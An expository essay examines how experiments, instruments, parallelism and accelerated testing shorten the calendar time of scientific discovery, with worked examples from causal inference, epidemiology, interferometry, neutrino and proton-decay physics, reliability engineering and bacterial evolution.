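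A fast thinker could answer some causal questions without an experiment, and could often work out quickly which ones. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for turning a question about the effect of an intervention into one that observational data can answer. Mathematicians have proved that the rules are complete, so if they can't convert a question, no amount of observational data will answer it without further assumptions. Galles and Pearl give an efficient method for checking whether observational data can determine the effect of a single variable. But someone must first supply a diagram of which variables may affect which.

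### Counting the experiments

If nobody has the diagram, how many experiments would it take to draw one? Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, worked this out for an idealised case. They assume that:

- no unmeasured factor affects two or more of the variables
- there are no feedback loops
- no two effects cancel exactly
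- the experimenter can set any variable
- the data are perfect, so chance never hides or mimics a relationship.

With perfect data, observation shows which pairs of variables are directly linked, but often not which variable affects the other. Three variables can form 25 causal structures, and observation cannot distinguish between the six in which every pair is linked. An experiment can reveal the direction by setting one variable's value at random. This removes every other influence on that variable, so any other variable that still changes with it must be affected by it.

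The textbook method of varying one thing while holding everything else constant is far too slow here. For just 10 genes with three levels of activity each, it could take 295,245 experiments. Eberhardt and colleagues show that for *N* variables, where *N* is greater than two, *N* − 1 experiments always suffice if each randomises one variable and the analyst also uses the correlations among the rest. In the worst case, no method that randomises one variable at a time can use fewer, so 1,000 variables would require 999 experiments.

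Randomising many variables at once greatly reduces the number of experiments needed. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012, first presented in 2005), Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines put the number at about log₂ *N* for *N* variables, plus one more when *N* is an exact power of two. For 1,000 variables, log₂ *N* is 9.97, so ten experiments are enough.

To see why, we can give each variable a different ten-digit binary label, using any of the 1,024 except the one that is all ones. In the first experiment we randomise every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of the pair and leaves the other alone. If the variable left alone responds directly, we have found the link and its direction. If it doesn't, either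 the link runs the other way or there is none. Another experiment always settles which, either by randomising only the other variable or by leaving both alone and showing whether they are directly linked.

The experiments can take little calendar time because none of them has to be designed using the result of another. The labels determine all ten in advance, and the 999 single-variable experiments can also be run in any order. If each experiment takes a day, the 999 would take 2.7 years one after another, but a laboratory with enough equipment could run either set in one day. The serial depth of this idealised problem is one, which counts against the claim that finding causes inherently requires a long chain of experiments.

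Real problems are harder, though. Each of the ten experiments randomises up to about 500 variables at once, and with real data, picking out one influence among hundreds could take a vast number of samples. Interfering with 500 of a cell's genes might also kill the cell. If an experimenter can set at most four variables at a time, the formula from Eberhardt and colleagues gives 499 experiments for 1,000 variables. Their results don't cover feedback, which is common among genes, or hidden common causes, which they call the typical situation in science. They conjecture that 2 log₂ *N* experiments are enough when there are hidden causes, or about 20 for 1,000 variables. Even a complete diagram would show only what affects what, and finding out how each effect works would take further experiments.

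### Smoking and hormone therapy

Medicine has tried both observation and intervention, with very different results. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer in British hospitals with 649 similar men who had other illnesses. Two of the cancer patients had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. Doll and Hill then sent a questionnaire to Britain's doctors, got about 40,000 usable replies, and waited to see how many of the doctors died and from what causes. By 1956 the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per thousand among non-smokers and 1.66 per thousand among heavy smokers, about 24 times as high.

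The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that the link between smoking and lung cancer was only a correlation. He suggested that some people might have genes that made them more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. He also suggested that the early stages of cancer could irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke for relief.

In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed how extreme Fisher's gene would have to be. Suppose smoking has no effect on cancer risk, and a gene that multiplies the risk by *r* is present in a fraction *p*₁ of smokers and *p*₀ of non-smokers. The smokers' risk is then (1 + *p*₁(*r* − 1)) / (1 + *p*₀(*r* − 1)) times that of non-smokers. If the gene is more common in smokers, this ratio is less than *p*₁/*p*₀, however large *r* is. To explain why heavy smokers had 24 times the risk of non-smokers, the gene would have to be more than 24 times as common in them.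 Nobody had found anything like that, and a gene couldn't easily explain why people who gave up smoking had a lower risk than those who continued. The US Surgeon General declared smoking a cause of lung cancer in men in 1964, without a randomised trial.

A trial of smoking would have been unethical. It would also have been slow, because lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking. Doll and Hill could instead ask patients about their past decades of smoking. Observation can use years that have already passed, which an intervention can't do because it has to start now.

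Observational research misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy. In 1991 the Nurses' Health Study reported on 48,470 postmenopausal American women. Those taking oestrogen had a 44 per cent lower risk of serious heart disease than those who had never taken it, after the researchers adjusted for known risk factors. Many doctors began to prescribe hormones partly to protect the heart. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The researchers stopped this trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. The women on hormones had a 29 per cent higher risk of heart disease and a 26 per cent higher risk of breast cancer. The increase in heart disease was only just statistically significant, but the trial clearly ruled out a reduction close to the 44 per cent seen in the nurses.

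Cornfield's argument shows why the nurses' result was open to many more rival explanations than the 24-fold difference for smoking, which had very few. Women who didn't take hormones had about 1.8 times the risk of those who did, so a hidden risk factor would only have to be somewhat more than 1.8 times as common among them to explain the difference. Poverty or poor general health might well be that much more common.

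Better analysis of the existing data could have avoided some of the mistake. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and his colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as if it came from a trial, following each woman from when she started hormones. The original analysis had compared current users with women who had never used hormones, so it tended to miss women who had a heart attack soon after starting and then stopped taking them. In the new analysis the risk ratio rose to 0.96, or practically no effect. Much of the remaining gap with the trial disappeared when they accounted for how long after the menopause the women had started. But the reanalysis came six years after the trial had exposed the problem, and without the trial it would have been hard to know which analysis to trust.

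### Trial and error

Anissimov mentions experimentation and trial and error together, but they have different purposes. An experiment that tests a cause has to distinguish between rival explanations. In trial and error, people try candidates one after another or side by side because they can't predict from theory which will work, and they may not care why the successful one works.

Between 1909 and 1912, Alwin Mittasch's team at the German company BASF ran about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 candidate catalysts (substances that speed up a chemical reaction without being used up) for making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. An iron ore from Sweden worked well early on, while pure iron worked badly. The team found that small amounts of other substances in the ore made the difference, and this led to a catalyst that industry still uses in much the same form. Chemists did not work out in detail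 how nitrogen reacts on the iron's surface until the 1970s and 1980s.

Better thinking should help more with trial and error than with testing causes. If a theory could predict which of the 2,500 candidates would work, almost all of the tests would be unnecessary. But when two causal explanations predict identical observations, no theory can settle which is right, because the data needed to tell them apart are missing. The chemist with the plate of 96 compounds does both kinds of work. She tries many compounds because she can't predict which will slow the bacteria, and she keeps an untreated culture to tell whether a compound was the cause.

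### Waiting for the sky

Observation can be slower than experiment, because an observer may have to wait for something to happen. The last supernova, or exploding star, that people definitely saw in our galaxy appeared in 1604. In 1987 a star exploded in a small neighbouring galaxy, and detectors on Earth caught about two dozen of the neutrinos, or particles, that escaped from its collapsing core. Astronomers are still waiting for another explosion close enough to repeat the measurement. They can find thousands of supernovae a year by watching many distant galaxies at once, much like running experiments in parallel. But those supernovae are too far away for present detectors to pick up their neutrinos.

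Total solar eclipses are more frequent, occurring somewhere on Earth about every 18 months, but clouds and war can still prevent astronomers from observing them, as they did before the 1919 test of Einstein's theory. From 1969, radio astronomers could measure the sun's bending of light without an eclipse, because the sun's glare doesn't drown out a strong radio source. One such source, the quasar 3C 279, passes behind the sun every October.

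Irwin Shapiro had meanwhile found a way to send a signal past the sun instead of waiting for starlight. He realised that general relativity implied a radar pulse would take slightly longer to return if it passed close to the sun. In 1966 and 1967 his team bounced pulses off Venus and Mercury when they were on the far side of the sun, and measured a delay of up to about 200 microseconds, as the theory predicted. They still had to wait for the planets to line up, but Mercury reaches the far side of the sun about three times a year.

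## What does an experiment magnify, and how does that save time?

Besides sending their own signals, as Shapiro did, experimenters can save time by magnifying an effect, because a bigger effect takes less time to measure. In *Think Twice*, Anissimov writes that many scientific revolutions start with peculiar phenomena that a carefully designed experiment magnifies, and he gives the double-slit experiment as an example. He doesn't mention that magnification can also shorten experiments.

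### Two slits and a screen

In the double-slit experiment, light of a single colour passes through two narrow parallel slits and falls on a screen. The middle of the screen is equally far from both slits, so the two light waves arrive in step and make a bright band. A little to one side, light from one slit has further to travel. Where the difference is half a wavelength, the crests of one wave meet the troughs of the other and the screen is dark. Where it is a whole wavelength, the waves are back in step and the screen is bright again.

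Suppose the slits are a distance *d* apart, the screen is a distance *L* away, and a point on it lies a distance *x* from the middle. By Pythagoras, the squares of the two path lengths are *L*² + (*x* + *d*/2)² and *L*² + (*x* − *d*/2)², which differ by 2*xd*. A difference between two squares equals the difference between the lengths times their sum, and if the screen is far away the sum is very nearly 2*L*. The paths therefore differ by about *xd*/*L*. Bright bands appear where this is a whole number of wavelengths, so for light of wavelength λ the distance from one bright band to the next is

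λ*L*/*d*

For light of 500 nanometres, slits 0.1 millimetres apart and a screen one metre away, the bands, or fringes, are 5 millimetres apart. That is 10,000 times the distance between the crests of the light wave, and large enough to measure with a ruler.

The formula also helps explain why people don't see fringes at home. Daylight from two windows a metre apart, falling on a wall five metres away, would make fringes only 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre apart. Even those would blur together, because daylight mixes many colours and comes from the whole sky. People therefore can't tell from ordinary sight that adding light to a place can make it darker. This happens in the experiment's dark bands, which become brighter when the experimenter covers one slit.

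Thomas Young described a simpler version to the Royal Society in November 1803, in *The Bakerian Lecture. Experiments and Calculations relative to physical Optics*. He let sunlight into a room through a needle hole and held a slip of card less than a millimetre wide in the beam. Light passing on both sides of the card made fringes inside its shadow. When he blocked the light on one side, the fringes vanished, although light from the other side still arrived. He said that anyone could repeat this "whenever the sun shines". His account of the two-slit version appeared only in 1807, according to Physics World's *The double-slit experiment* (2002).

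Young used such fringes to calculate a wavelength of about 0.65 thousandths of a millimetre, which is roughly right. Several of his measurements came from a book Newton had published 99 years earlier. Newton had measured the shadows of knives and of a hair without realising that the wavelength of light could be calculated from them. Young needed only his idea for that part of the discovery, but he had to do an experiment for the test with the blocked beam.

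### From three months to a few minutes

Young's fringes appeared at once because sunlight is bright. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light comes in indivisible packets, now called photons, and J. J. Thomson suspected that very faint light might contain too few packets at a time to interfere. Skulls in the Stars' *Taylor sees the (feeble) light (1909)* (2018) describes how Geoffrey Ingram Taylor tested this in Cambridge. He dimmed a light source with smoked glass and took five photographs of the fringes, aiming to give each plate the same total light at a different rate. The exposure with the faintest light took three months, and its fringes were as sharp as those made with brighter light.

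Other accounts of Taylor's exposures give different but compatible times. Princeton University gives 2,000 hours, which is 83 days. The Cavendish Laboratory's *G.I. Taylor's demonstration of diffraction bands caused by a thin wire* shows two of the photographs, with exposures of 4 minutes and 400 hours. The story goes that Taylor went sailing while he waited.

Each photon crossed his apparatus in a few billionths of a second. The three months went on collecting enough of them to darken a photographic plate, and a plate wastes most of the light that reaches it. Luo, Francis and colleagues (2024), in *Young's Double-Slit Interference Demonstration with Single Photons*, describe a version for undergraduates that detects about seven photons a second and shows a recognisable pattern in about 15 minutes. (They also took a finer scan of 341 positions at ten seconds each. The paper says this took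 21 minutes, but 341 times ten seconds is nearly an hour.)

Most of those 15 minutes is still wasted, because Luo and colleagues slide a single detector, behind an opening at most 0.7 millimetres wide, across a pattern 25 millimetres wide. At any moment, about 35 of every 36 photons go unrecorded. A camera that detected single photons as efficiently would record the whole pattern at once and collect the same amount of light in about 25 seconds. Such cameras cost $40,000 to $80,000, which the team thought too expensive for a teaching laboratory.

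Electrons also behave as waves, but with far shorter wavelengths. At the 50,000 volts typical of these experiments, the wavelength is about 5 trillionths of a metre, so slits 0.1 millimetres apart would give fringes only 50 nanometres apart on a screen a metre away. Richard Feynman told his students in the early 1960s not to attempt the experiment, because the apparatus would have to be impossibly small. Physics World points out that Claus Jönsson had already done it in Germany in 1961.

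Akira Tonomura's team at Hitachi filmed the pattern building up from single electrons and published the result in 1989. Hitachi's *Double-slit experiment* says that each electron crossed the metre-long microscope in a hundred-millionth of a second, and that clear fringes took 20 minutes to appear. It gives the rate as ten electrons a second, while Tonomura himself wrote only that there were fewer than 1,000 a second. At either rate, the microscope was empty more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Even at a million electrons a second, it would have been empty 99 per cent of the time, and the pattern would have formed in about a second if his detector could have kept up. Some later detectors can record a million frames a second.

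Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (*Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, 2025) have since produced fringes with balls of more than 7,000 sodium atoms. The balls have a wavelength of 10 to 22 millionths of a nanometre, so the slits in the example above would spread their fringes by less than the width of an atom. The team instead used three gratings made of laser light, each acting like a long row of slits 133 nanometres apart. The fringes have the same spacing as the gratings, roughly ten million times the wavelength. Each particle flies through in about 12 thousandths of a second, but the fringes have to stay in place while the team counts enough particles. The fringes drifted by no more than 3 to 5 nanometres over several hours.

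Ordinary particles passing through gratings can also cast a striped shadow, so the fringes alone didn't show that the sodium balls were behaving as waves. Pedalino and colleagues therefore varied the power of the middle laser, because quantum theory and classical physics predict different changes in the contrast between light and dark stripes. The data matched quantum theory. With heavier balls the contrast rose from about 10 per cent to as much as 66 per cent, but this couldn't distinguish the theories because both predicted nearly the same stripes. Magnifying an effect saves time only if the rival theories make different predictions about it. The team calculates that slowing the heavier balls from 160 to about 25 metres a second would lengthen their wavelength enough to separate the predictions, but someone first has to build a source that can do this.

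### Signal, noise and waiting

Most measurements contain random error, or noise, and repeating them helps because some errors cancel. If one measurement has a typical error σ, the average of *N* independent measurements has an error of σ/√*N*. To measure an effect of size *S* with an error *R* times smaller than the effect, an experimenter needs

*N* = (*R*σ/*S*)²

measurements. Suppose the effect is as large as the error in one reading, and she wants to know its size to within a tenth. She needs 100 readings, or 100 days at one a day. An instrument that doubles the effect without adding noise cuts this to 25 days, and one that makes it ten times as large needs only a day. Cutting the noise by the same factors saves just as much. A better instrument is therefore a way to buy calendar time, and the price is good because the time saved grows with the square of the improvement.

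Increasing the contrast of a set of fringes saves more time than collecting more particles per second, because the random variation in a count grows with the count. If counting is the only source of error, *N* particles determine the contrast to within about √(2/*N*). Detecting a contrast of 10 per cent at five times the error takes 5,000 particles, while a contrast of 20 per cent takes 1,250. Doubling the contrast therefore cuts the time needed to a quarter, but doubling the number of particles per second only halves it.

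Averaging doesn't remove an error that is the same every time, such as one from a badly calibrated scale. Long measurements also give the apparatus more time to drift. Tonomura's fringes would have disappeared if they had moved by a fraction of their spacing during the 20 minutes, so a faster detector would have made his experiment easier as well as shorter.

### Do experimenters create phenomena?

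In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking made a bolder claim than Anissimov's. He argued that experimenters often create phenomena, which may not have existed anywhere in a pure state before. His main example is the Hall effect. When a current flows through a conductor at right angles to a magnetic field, a voltage appears across the conductor. Nature has plenty of currents and magnetic fields, but Hacking thought it had nothing like the clean arrangement Edwin Hall used to produce the effect in 1879.

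One objection is that Hall created the arrangement and not the effect. Currents of the same kind flowed in the upper atmosphere long before 1879, as charged particles moved through the Earth's magnetic field. Interference is a better counterexample, because people had seen it without knowing what it was. Young used it to explain the extra coloured arches that sometimes appear inside a rainbow. A Dr Langwith had described several of these in 1722, including a faint purple one that kept vanishing and returning.

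The objection seems right about what exists, but Hacking's view explains better why experiments save time. Young calculated that the extra arches appear only when the raindrops are nearly equal in size, about a third of a millimetre across, which doesn't happen often. Someone studying interference in rainbows would have had to wait for the right shower and then work quickly. With a slip of card, Young could produce fringes on any sunny day and change one thing at a time. Still, although somebody has to build an apparatus for an effect that occurs nowhere else, old records of a natural effect may be enough for a good thinker, as Langwith's letter was for Young's account of the rainbow.

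### Waiting for the instrument

Sometimes the instrument an experiment needs already exists but belongs to someone else. In 1974, about 15 years before Tonomura's paper, three physicists in Bologna recorded fringes from single electrons. They had learnt that two anatomy professors in Milan had bought a suitable image intensifier, and asked to borrow it. An AI that knew what equipment every laboratory owned could find many more chances to borrow.

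Physicists had to build JUNO, an underground detector in southern China, rather than borrow an existing instrument. It contains 20,000 tonnes of a liquid that flashes when a neutrino reacts in it, and it sits about 52.5 kilometres from the nuclear reactors whose neutrinos it detects. Construction began in 2015, and the detector started taking data in August 2025. By November, *First measurement of reactor neutrino oscillations at JUNO* (Bessonov, Biaré et al., 2025) had reported measurements of two of the numbers that govern how neutrinos change from one type to another. The measurements used 59.1 days of data and were 1.6 times as precise as all earlier ones combined. Building the detector took about 65 times as long as collecting that data.

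The size of the detector is what made the measuring so short. *Probing damping effects in neutrino oscillations with 207 days of JUNO data* (2026) reports more than 8,200 reactions in 207.2 days, or about 40 a day. A detector with a twentieth of the liquid would catch two a day and would have needed more than three years to collect as many reactions as JUNO did in its first 59 days. (Size matters even more in searches for events as rare as proton decay, if protons decay at all.)

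JUNO's results also show that averaging has limits. The later data cover 3.5 times as many days, so random errors should have shrunk by a factor of √3.5, or 1.87. But the quoted error on one of the two numbers shrank by a factor of only 1.36, from 0.0087 to 0.0064, and the error on the other by a factor of 1.54. This is probably partly because some uncertainties, such as the 1.2 per cent on each reactor's output, don't shrink as neutrinos accumulate. JUNO's main goal is to find the order of the three neutrino masses, which the collaboration expects to take more than six years of data.

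LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, splits a laser beam in two, sends the halves down four-kilometre arms and recombines them, so a tiny change in an arm's length changes how the waves overlap. This is Young's interference again, used to measure a distance instead of a wavelength. Construction began in 1994. The first version collected data at intervals from 2002 to 2010 and detected no gravitational waves. Engineers then spent about five years installing and tuning better equipment. In September 2015, days before the first observing run officially began, the new detectors recorded two black holes merging. The signal lasted about a fifth of a second and changed the length of each arm by a few thousandths of the width of a proton.

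Upgrading LIGO saved more time than the square-root rule suggests. A gravitational wave weakens in proportion to the distance it travels, so a detector twice as sensitive can detect mergers twice as far away in every direction. It covers eight times the volume of space and should record about eight times as many mergers. The new LIGO was at least three times as sensitive as the old one at the most useful frequencies, so each day of observation was worth about 27 of the old days. If the old detectors had kept running during the five years of upgrades, they should have recorded about as many mergers as the new ones would in ten weeks.

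Particle physicists face the longest wait. CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, wants to build the Future Circular Collider in a tunnel about 91 kilometres around. Its member states expect to decide around 2028 whether to build it. If they approve it, digging would start in the early 2030s and the first collisions would come in the mid to late 2040s. A more powerful version, colliding protons, would follow in the same tunnel in the 2070s. CERN is also upgrading its current collider, the Large Hadron Collider, to produce collisions at a much higher rate from about 2030.

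### What could physicists learn without a collider?

Physicists can learn new things about subatomic particles without a collider, so Kelly's claim on The Technium that they would learn nothing new is false if taken literally. They discovered the positron in 1932 and the muon in 1936 by studying cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach the Earth from space. The first convincing evidence that neutrinos have mass came in 1998, from neutrinos that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. JUNO, which also studies neutrinos, doesn't use a collider either.

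Smarter physicists could also learn more from collisions that have already happened. In 2017 a group that included Jesse Thaler of MIT used public data from CMS, one of the Large Hadron Collider's experiments, to reveal a pattern in how sprays of particles divide. But bunches of protons cross inside the detector up to 40 million times a second, and electronics and software keep at most a few thousand of those crossings each second. Smarter physicists could help choose which ones to keep, but nobody can analyse the discarded ones later.

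Kelly's argument is stronger if he means particles too heavy for past machines to make. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, but their theory didn't say how heavy it was. By 2011, precise measurements of other particles suggested that the Higgs, if it existed, probably had a mass below about 160 gigaelectronvolts (the unit physicists use for particle masses). This was a success for thinking about existing data, although the data came largely from earlier colliders. The Large Hadron Collider began high-energy collisions in March 2010, and by July 2012 its physicists had found the particle at 125 gigaelectronvolts. If a new particle is so heavy that it hardly affects anything measured so far, rival theories about it will fit the existing data equally well.

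The most energetic cosmic rays strike particles in the air with about 30 times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful collider. But only about one arrives per square kilometre per century, and nobody knows in advance where it will land. A collider produces its weaker collisions hundreds of millions of times a second, in the middle of a detector. This saves an enormous amount of calendar time, even after two decades of planning and building.

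Better thinking might also shorten construction. In 2007 physicists at the SLAC laboratory in California sent electrons through 85 centimetres of plasma, a gas of charged particles. A few of the electrons doubled their energy from 42 to about 84 gigaelectronvolts, whereas SLAC's ordinary accelerator had needed three kilometres to reach 42. No one has yet built a collider this way, which would require dense beams of particles that all have nearly the same energy. A plasma collider might not need a 91-kilometre tunnel, but physicists will have to do experiments with plasma to find out whether one can work.

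## Which waits are set by nature, and can they be shortened?

A better instrument measures a process faster but doesn't speed up the process itself. Atoms decay, metal rusts and embryos grow at their own rates, and Kelly's argument depends on waits like these. How far an experimenter can shorten them depends largely on whether the process has a memory, meaning that its past affects what happens next.

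A process is memoryless if its chance of happening in the next hour is the same however long it has gone without happening. A radioactive atom that has lasted a thousand years is no closer to decaying than an identical one made this morning. Researchers can therefore watch many copies of a memoryless process briefly instead of watching one for a long time. This doesn't work for a path-dependent process, in which each stage needs the one before. An embryo, for example, can't grow fingers before it has an arm, and a thousand hen's eggs take the same 21 days to hatch as one egg.

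### Many protons instead of many years

Some theories that unify the forces of nature predict that protons, which are in the nucleus of every atom, eventually decay. If they do, their average lifetime is vastly longer than the 14 billion years the universe has existed, so nobody can watch one proton and wait. But the decay should be memoryless. If the average lifetime is τ, each proton has a chance of about *t*/τ of decaying within a much shorter time *t*, and *N* protons should produce

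*Nt*/τ

decays between them. Only the product of *N* and *t* matters, so watching 10³⁴ protons for one year does the work of watching a single proton for 10³⁴ years.

Super-Kamiokande is a tank of 50,000 tonnes of very pure water, a kilometre under a mountain in Japan. More than 11,000 light sensors on its inner wall detect the faint light that fast particles give off in water. In *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0*, Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020) looked for protons that turn into a positron and a neutral pion, two lighter particles. They used the 27,200 tonnes of water, containing about 9 × 10³³ protons, that were far enough from the wall to give reliable readings. They found no such decay in data from 1996 to 2018, which amounted to 450 kiloton-years (thousands of tonnes multiplied by years of observation).

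We can estimate the limit this puts on the lifetime. A kiloton of water contains 3.3 × 10³² protons, so 450 kiloton-years is 1.5 × 10³⁵ proton-years. The analysis would recognise about 37 per cent of decays, which leaves 5.6 × 10³⁴ proton-years. If the expected number of recognised decays is *m*, the chance of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ, which falls to 10 per cent when *m* is 2.3. Dividing 5.6 × 10³⁴ by 2.3 gives 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, the same lower limit Takenaka and colleagues report at 90 per cent confidence. It is still the strictest limit for this decay, according to *Understanding the impact of nuclear effects on proton decay searches* (2026).

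The limit has grown almost in proportion to exposure, which is the number of protons multiplied by the time spent watching them. In 1998 Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues reported a limit of 1.6 × 10³³ years in *Search for Proton Decay via p → e+π0*, using 25.5 kiloton-years of data from the same tank. By 2020 the exposure was about 18 times as large and the limit 15 times as high. Some of the increase came from better analysis instead of more waiting. Takenaka and colleagues improved the software that reconstructs each event, so they could include 4,700 tonnes of water near the wall that earlier searches had left out. Most of the data from that water already existed. The software would identify fewer decays there, but the extra water still added about as much as two more years of running would have.

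Super-Kamiokande would need about 70 years of data to test for proton lifetimes of up to 10³⁵ years. Physicists expect its larger successor, Hyper-Kamiokande, to do so in ten years.

Adding protons helps less once other events can be mistaken for the signal. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) reports one candidate event for each of the two decays, which is consistent with the number of false signals expected from atmospheric neutrinos. In a search with many false signals, sensitivity grows only with the square root of the exposure.

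### When more copies don't help

Manufactured parts are memoryless for only part of their lives. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, describes the failure rate of most products as a "bathtub" curve. The rate starts high, falls to a level that holds for most of the product's life, and rises as materials wear out. During the level period, a thousand pumps should break down about as many times in a month as one pump would in 83 years, if it were repaired each time. But engineers can't learn from that month about wear that begins in the tenth year, because none of the pumps is that old.

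Human deaths are a mixture too. Suppose one in a hundred people aged 60 dies each year and a new drug halves that rate. After two years, a trial with 10,000 people on the drug and 10,000 on a placebo should have about 100 deaths in the drug group and 200 in the placebo group, a difference far too large to blame on chance. A large trial could show within two years that the drug saves lives at 60, but not that it still works after 30 years or that anyone who takes it will live to 120.

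### Heavy use and heat

Engineers often have to predict wear long before it happens. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, mention communications satellites, whose builders may have only eight months to test parts that must last 10 or 15 years. Some products can be tested fast enough just by removing the idle time between uses. One washing-machine bearing typically lasts 12 years at eight loads a week, but about ten months at 16 loads a day, with each load causing the same wear at either rate.

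For parts that age chemically, engineers raise the temperature. Molecules need a certain amount of energy to react, called the activation energy *E*ₐ, and more of them have it when they are hot. In the late 1800s the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius found that the rate of a simple reaction is proportional to exp(−*E*ₐ/*kT*). Here *T* is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15) and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. Dividing the rate in a hot test by the rate in ordinary use gives the acceleration factor:

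AF = exp[(*E*ₐ/*k*)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

Suppose a chip normally runs at 55 °C, engineers test it at 125 °C, and its activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts. Then *E*ₐ/*k* is 8,123 and the difference between the two fractions is 0.0005358. Their product is 4.352, and e raised to that power is about 78. A 1,000-hour test, which takes about six weeks, is therefore equivalent to about 78,000 hours of normal use, or nearly nine years. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* uses a factor of 77 for the same temperatures.

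The result depends heavily on the activation energy. At 0.5 electronvolts, the same six weeks would equal only two and a half years, and at 0.9 they would equal 31 years. Engineers can estimate the right value by testing at several temperatures. In an example from Escobar and Meeker, none of 30 electronic devices failed at 10 °C, their normal temperature. Heat raised the share that failed to a tenth of the 100 devices tested at 40 °C, just under half of the 20 tested at 60 °C, and all but one of the 15 tested at 80 °C. The engineers could use this trend to estimate how long the devices would last at 10 °C, although none had failed there.

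### How accelerated tests mislead

NIST counts an acceleration as true only if the stress causes the same failures as ordinary use, just sooner. Too much heat can cause different failures. A hen's egg hatches after three weeks at about 38 °C, but ten minutes at 100 °C cooks it instead of making it hatch sooner.

Escobar and Meeker describe a test of LEDs at six temperatures and two levels of current. A new kind of failure appeared at the harshest setting. The engineers at first included those readings and got physically impossible estimates of how long the LEDs would last in ordinary use.

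A test that misses a failure is more dangerous, because its results look fine. Suppose the chip has a second weakness with an activation energy of only 0.3 electronvolts. Heating the chip from 55 to 125 °C makes this weakness develop 6.5 times faster, so for this weakness the 1,000 hours of testing equal only about nine months of use. If the weakness destroys chips in their second year, the test won't reveal it, even though the test seemed to cover nearly nine years.

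Escobar and Meeker quote the engineer R. A. Evans, who thought factors of 10 reasonable but wrote that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". The chip makers' factor of 77 is well above that, so it needs support from the physics of the failure or from long experience with similar chips. A good thinker could help a lot by predicting how a new material might fail, but somebody would still have to leave samples at 55 °C and wait to find out whether the prediction missed anything.

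### Shrinking the experiment

Making an experiment smaller can save enormous amounts of time if the slow part is diffusion, the spreading of molecules by random motion. A molecule that moves at random keeps doubling back, so the distance it covers grows only with the square root of time. The typical time to travel a distance *L* is

*t* = *L*²/2*D*

where *D*, the diffusion coefficient, is about 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for a small molecule in water. Crossing a millimetre takes 500 seconds, but crossing 10 micrometres, roughly the width of a human cell, takes 0.05 seconds. A distance 100 times shorter takes 10,000 times less time.

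Heat spreads through a still liquid by the same rule, which helps speed up PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. PCR heats and cools a sample about 30 times and usually takes an hour or more. In 2015 Jared Farrar and Carl Wittwer of the University of Utah copied short pieces of DNA in 15 to 60 seconds by using 10 to 20 times the usual concentration of the copying enzyme and small samples that changed temperature very quickly.

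Shrinking an experiment speeds up falling much less than diffusion, because the time a fall takes is proportional to the square root of its height. Shortening the drop from 56 metres to 56 micrometres, as with Anissimov's grain of diamond, makes it a thousand times quicker, while the same reduction in distance would make diffusion a trillion times quicker. The figure for falling roughly agrees with his estimate in *Think Twice* that thousands of such experiments would fit into the time of one full-sized drop.

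But each short drop provides far less information. Suppose one body accelerates a millionth less than another. After a fall of 56 metres, it is 56 micrometres behind, but after a fall of 56 micrometres, the gap is less than the width of an atom. If the error in measuring position stays the same, the short drop is a million times less precise. Averaging reduces error only by the square root of the number of drops, so Anissimov would need a trillion short drops to match one long one. Done one after another, they would take about a century, while the long drop takes 3.4 seconds. Tiny grains also tend to stick to surfaces, as dust can to a ceiling.

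To compare falling bodies precisely, physicists make the fall longer. Between 2016 and 2018, the French satellite MICROSCOPE compared metal cylinders that were in effect falling around the Earth for days at a time. It found no difference in their acceleration to within a few parts in 10¹⁵.

### Generations of bacteria and mice

Biologists can shorten the wait for cells to divide by choosing cells that divide quickly, but not by shrinking the flask. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in a rich broth, and *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium, takes less than ten. Human cells in the laboratory typically take about a day.

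Ageing takes much longer to study. Laboratory mice live for two to three years, so finding out whether a drug lengthens their lives takes at least that long. The roundworm *C. elegans* lives for about three weeks, and biologists have used it to find genes that affect ageing, but something that lengthens a worm's life may not lengthen a person's. An early measurement that predicted lifespan would save more time, but researchers would first have to show that it was reliable.

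Another way to save time is to start with old animals. In 2009 American researchers reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice that first took it at 600 days old. They started late only because they had trouble preparing the drug so that it would survive in food, but the delay let them use ageing that had already happened, much as Doll and Hill used their patients' past decades of smoking.

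Richard Lenski's evolution experiment has been running since February 1988, when he started 12 populations of *E. coli* in flasks of sugary broth. Each day, someone moves 1 per cent of each population into fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold. That takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). The bacteria have now passed 80,000 generations, which would take people about two million years.

After about 15 years, one population began to feed on citrate, which had always been in the broth but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. If this had required just one rare mutation, the wait would have been memoryless, and a large enough number of the original bacteria should have produced citrate-eaters straight away. Lenski's group had frozen samples every 500 generations, so his student Zachary Blount could thaw them and let them evolve again. He found no citrate-eaters among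 trillions of the original bacteria, but several among descendants of samples from generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier change had evidently made the final step much more likely. Blount could start from these later samples without repeating eight years of growth.

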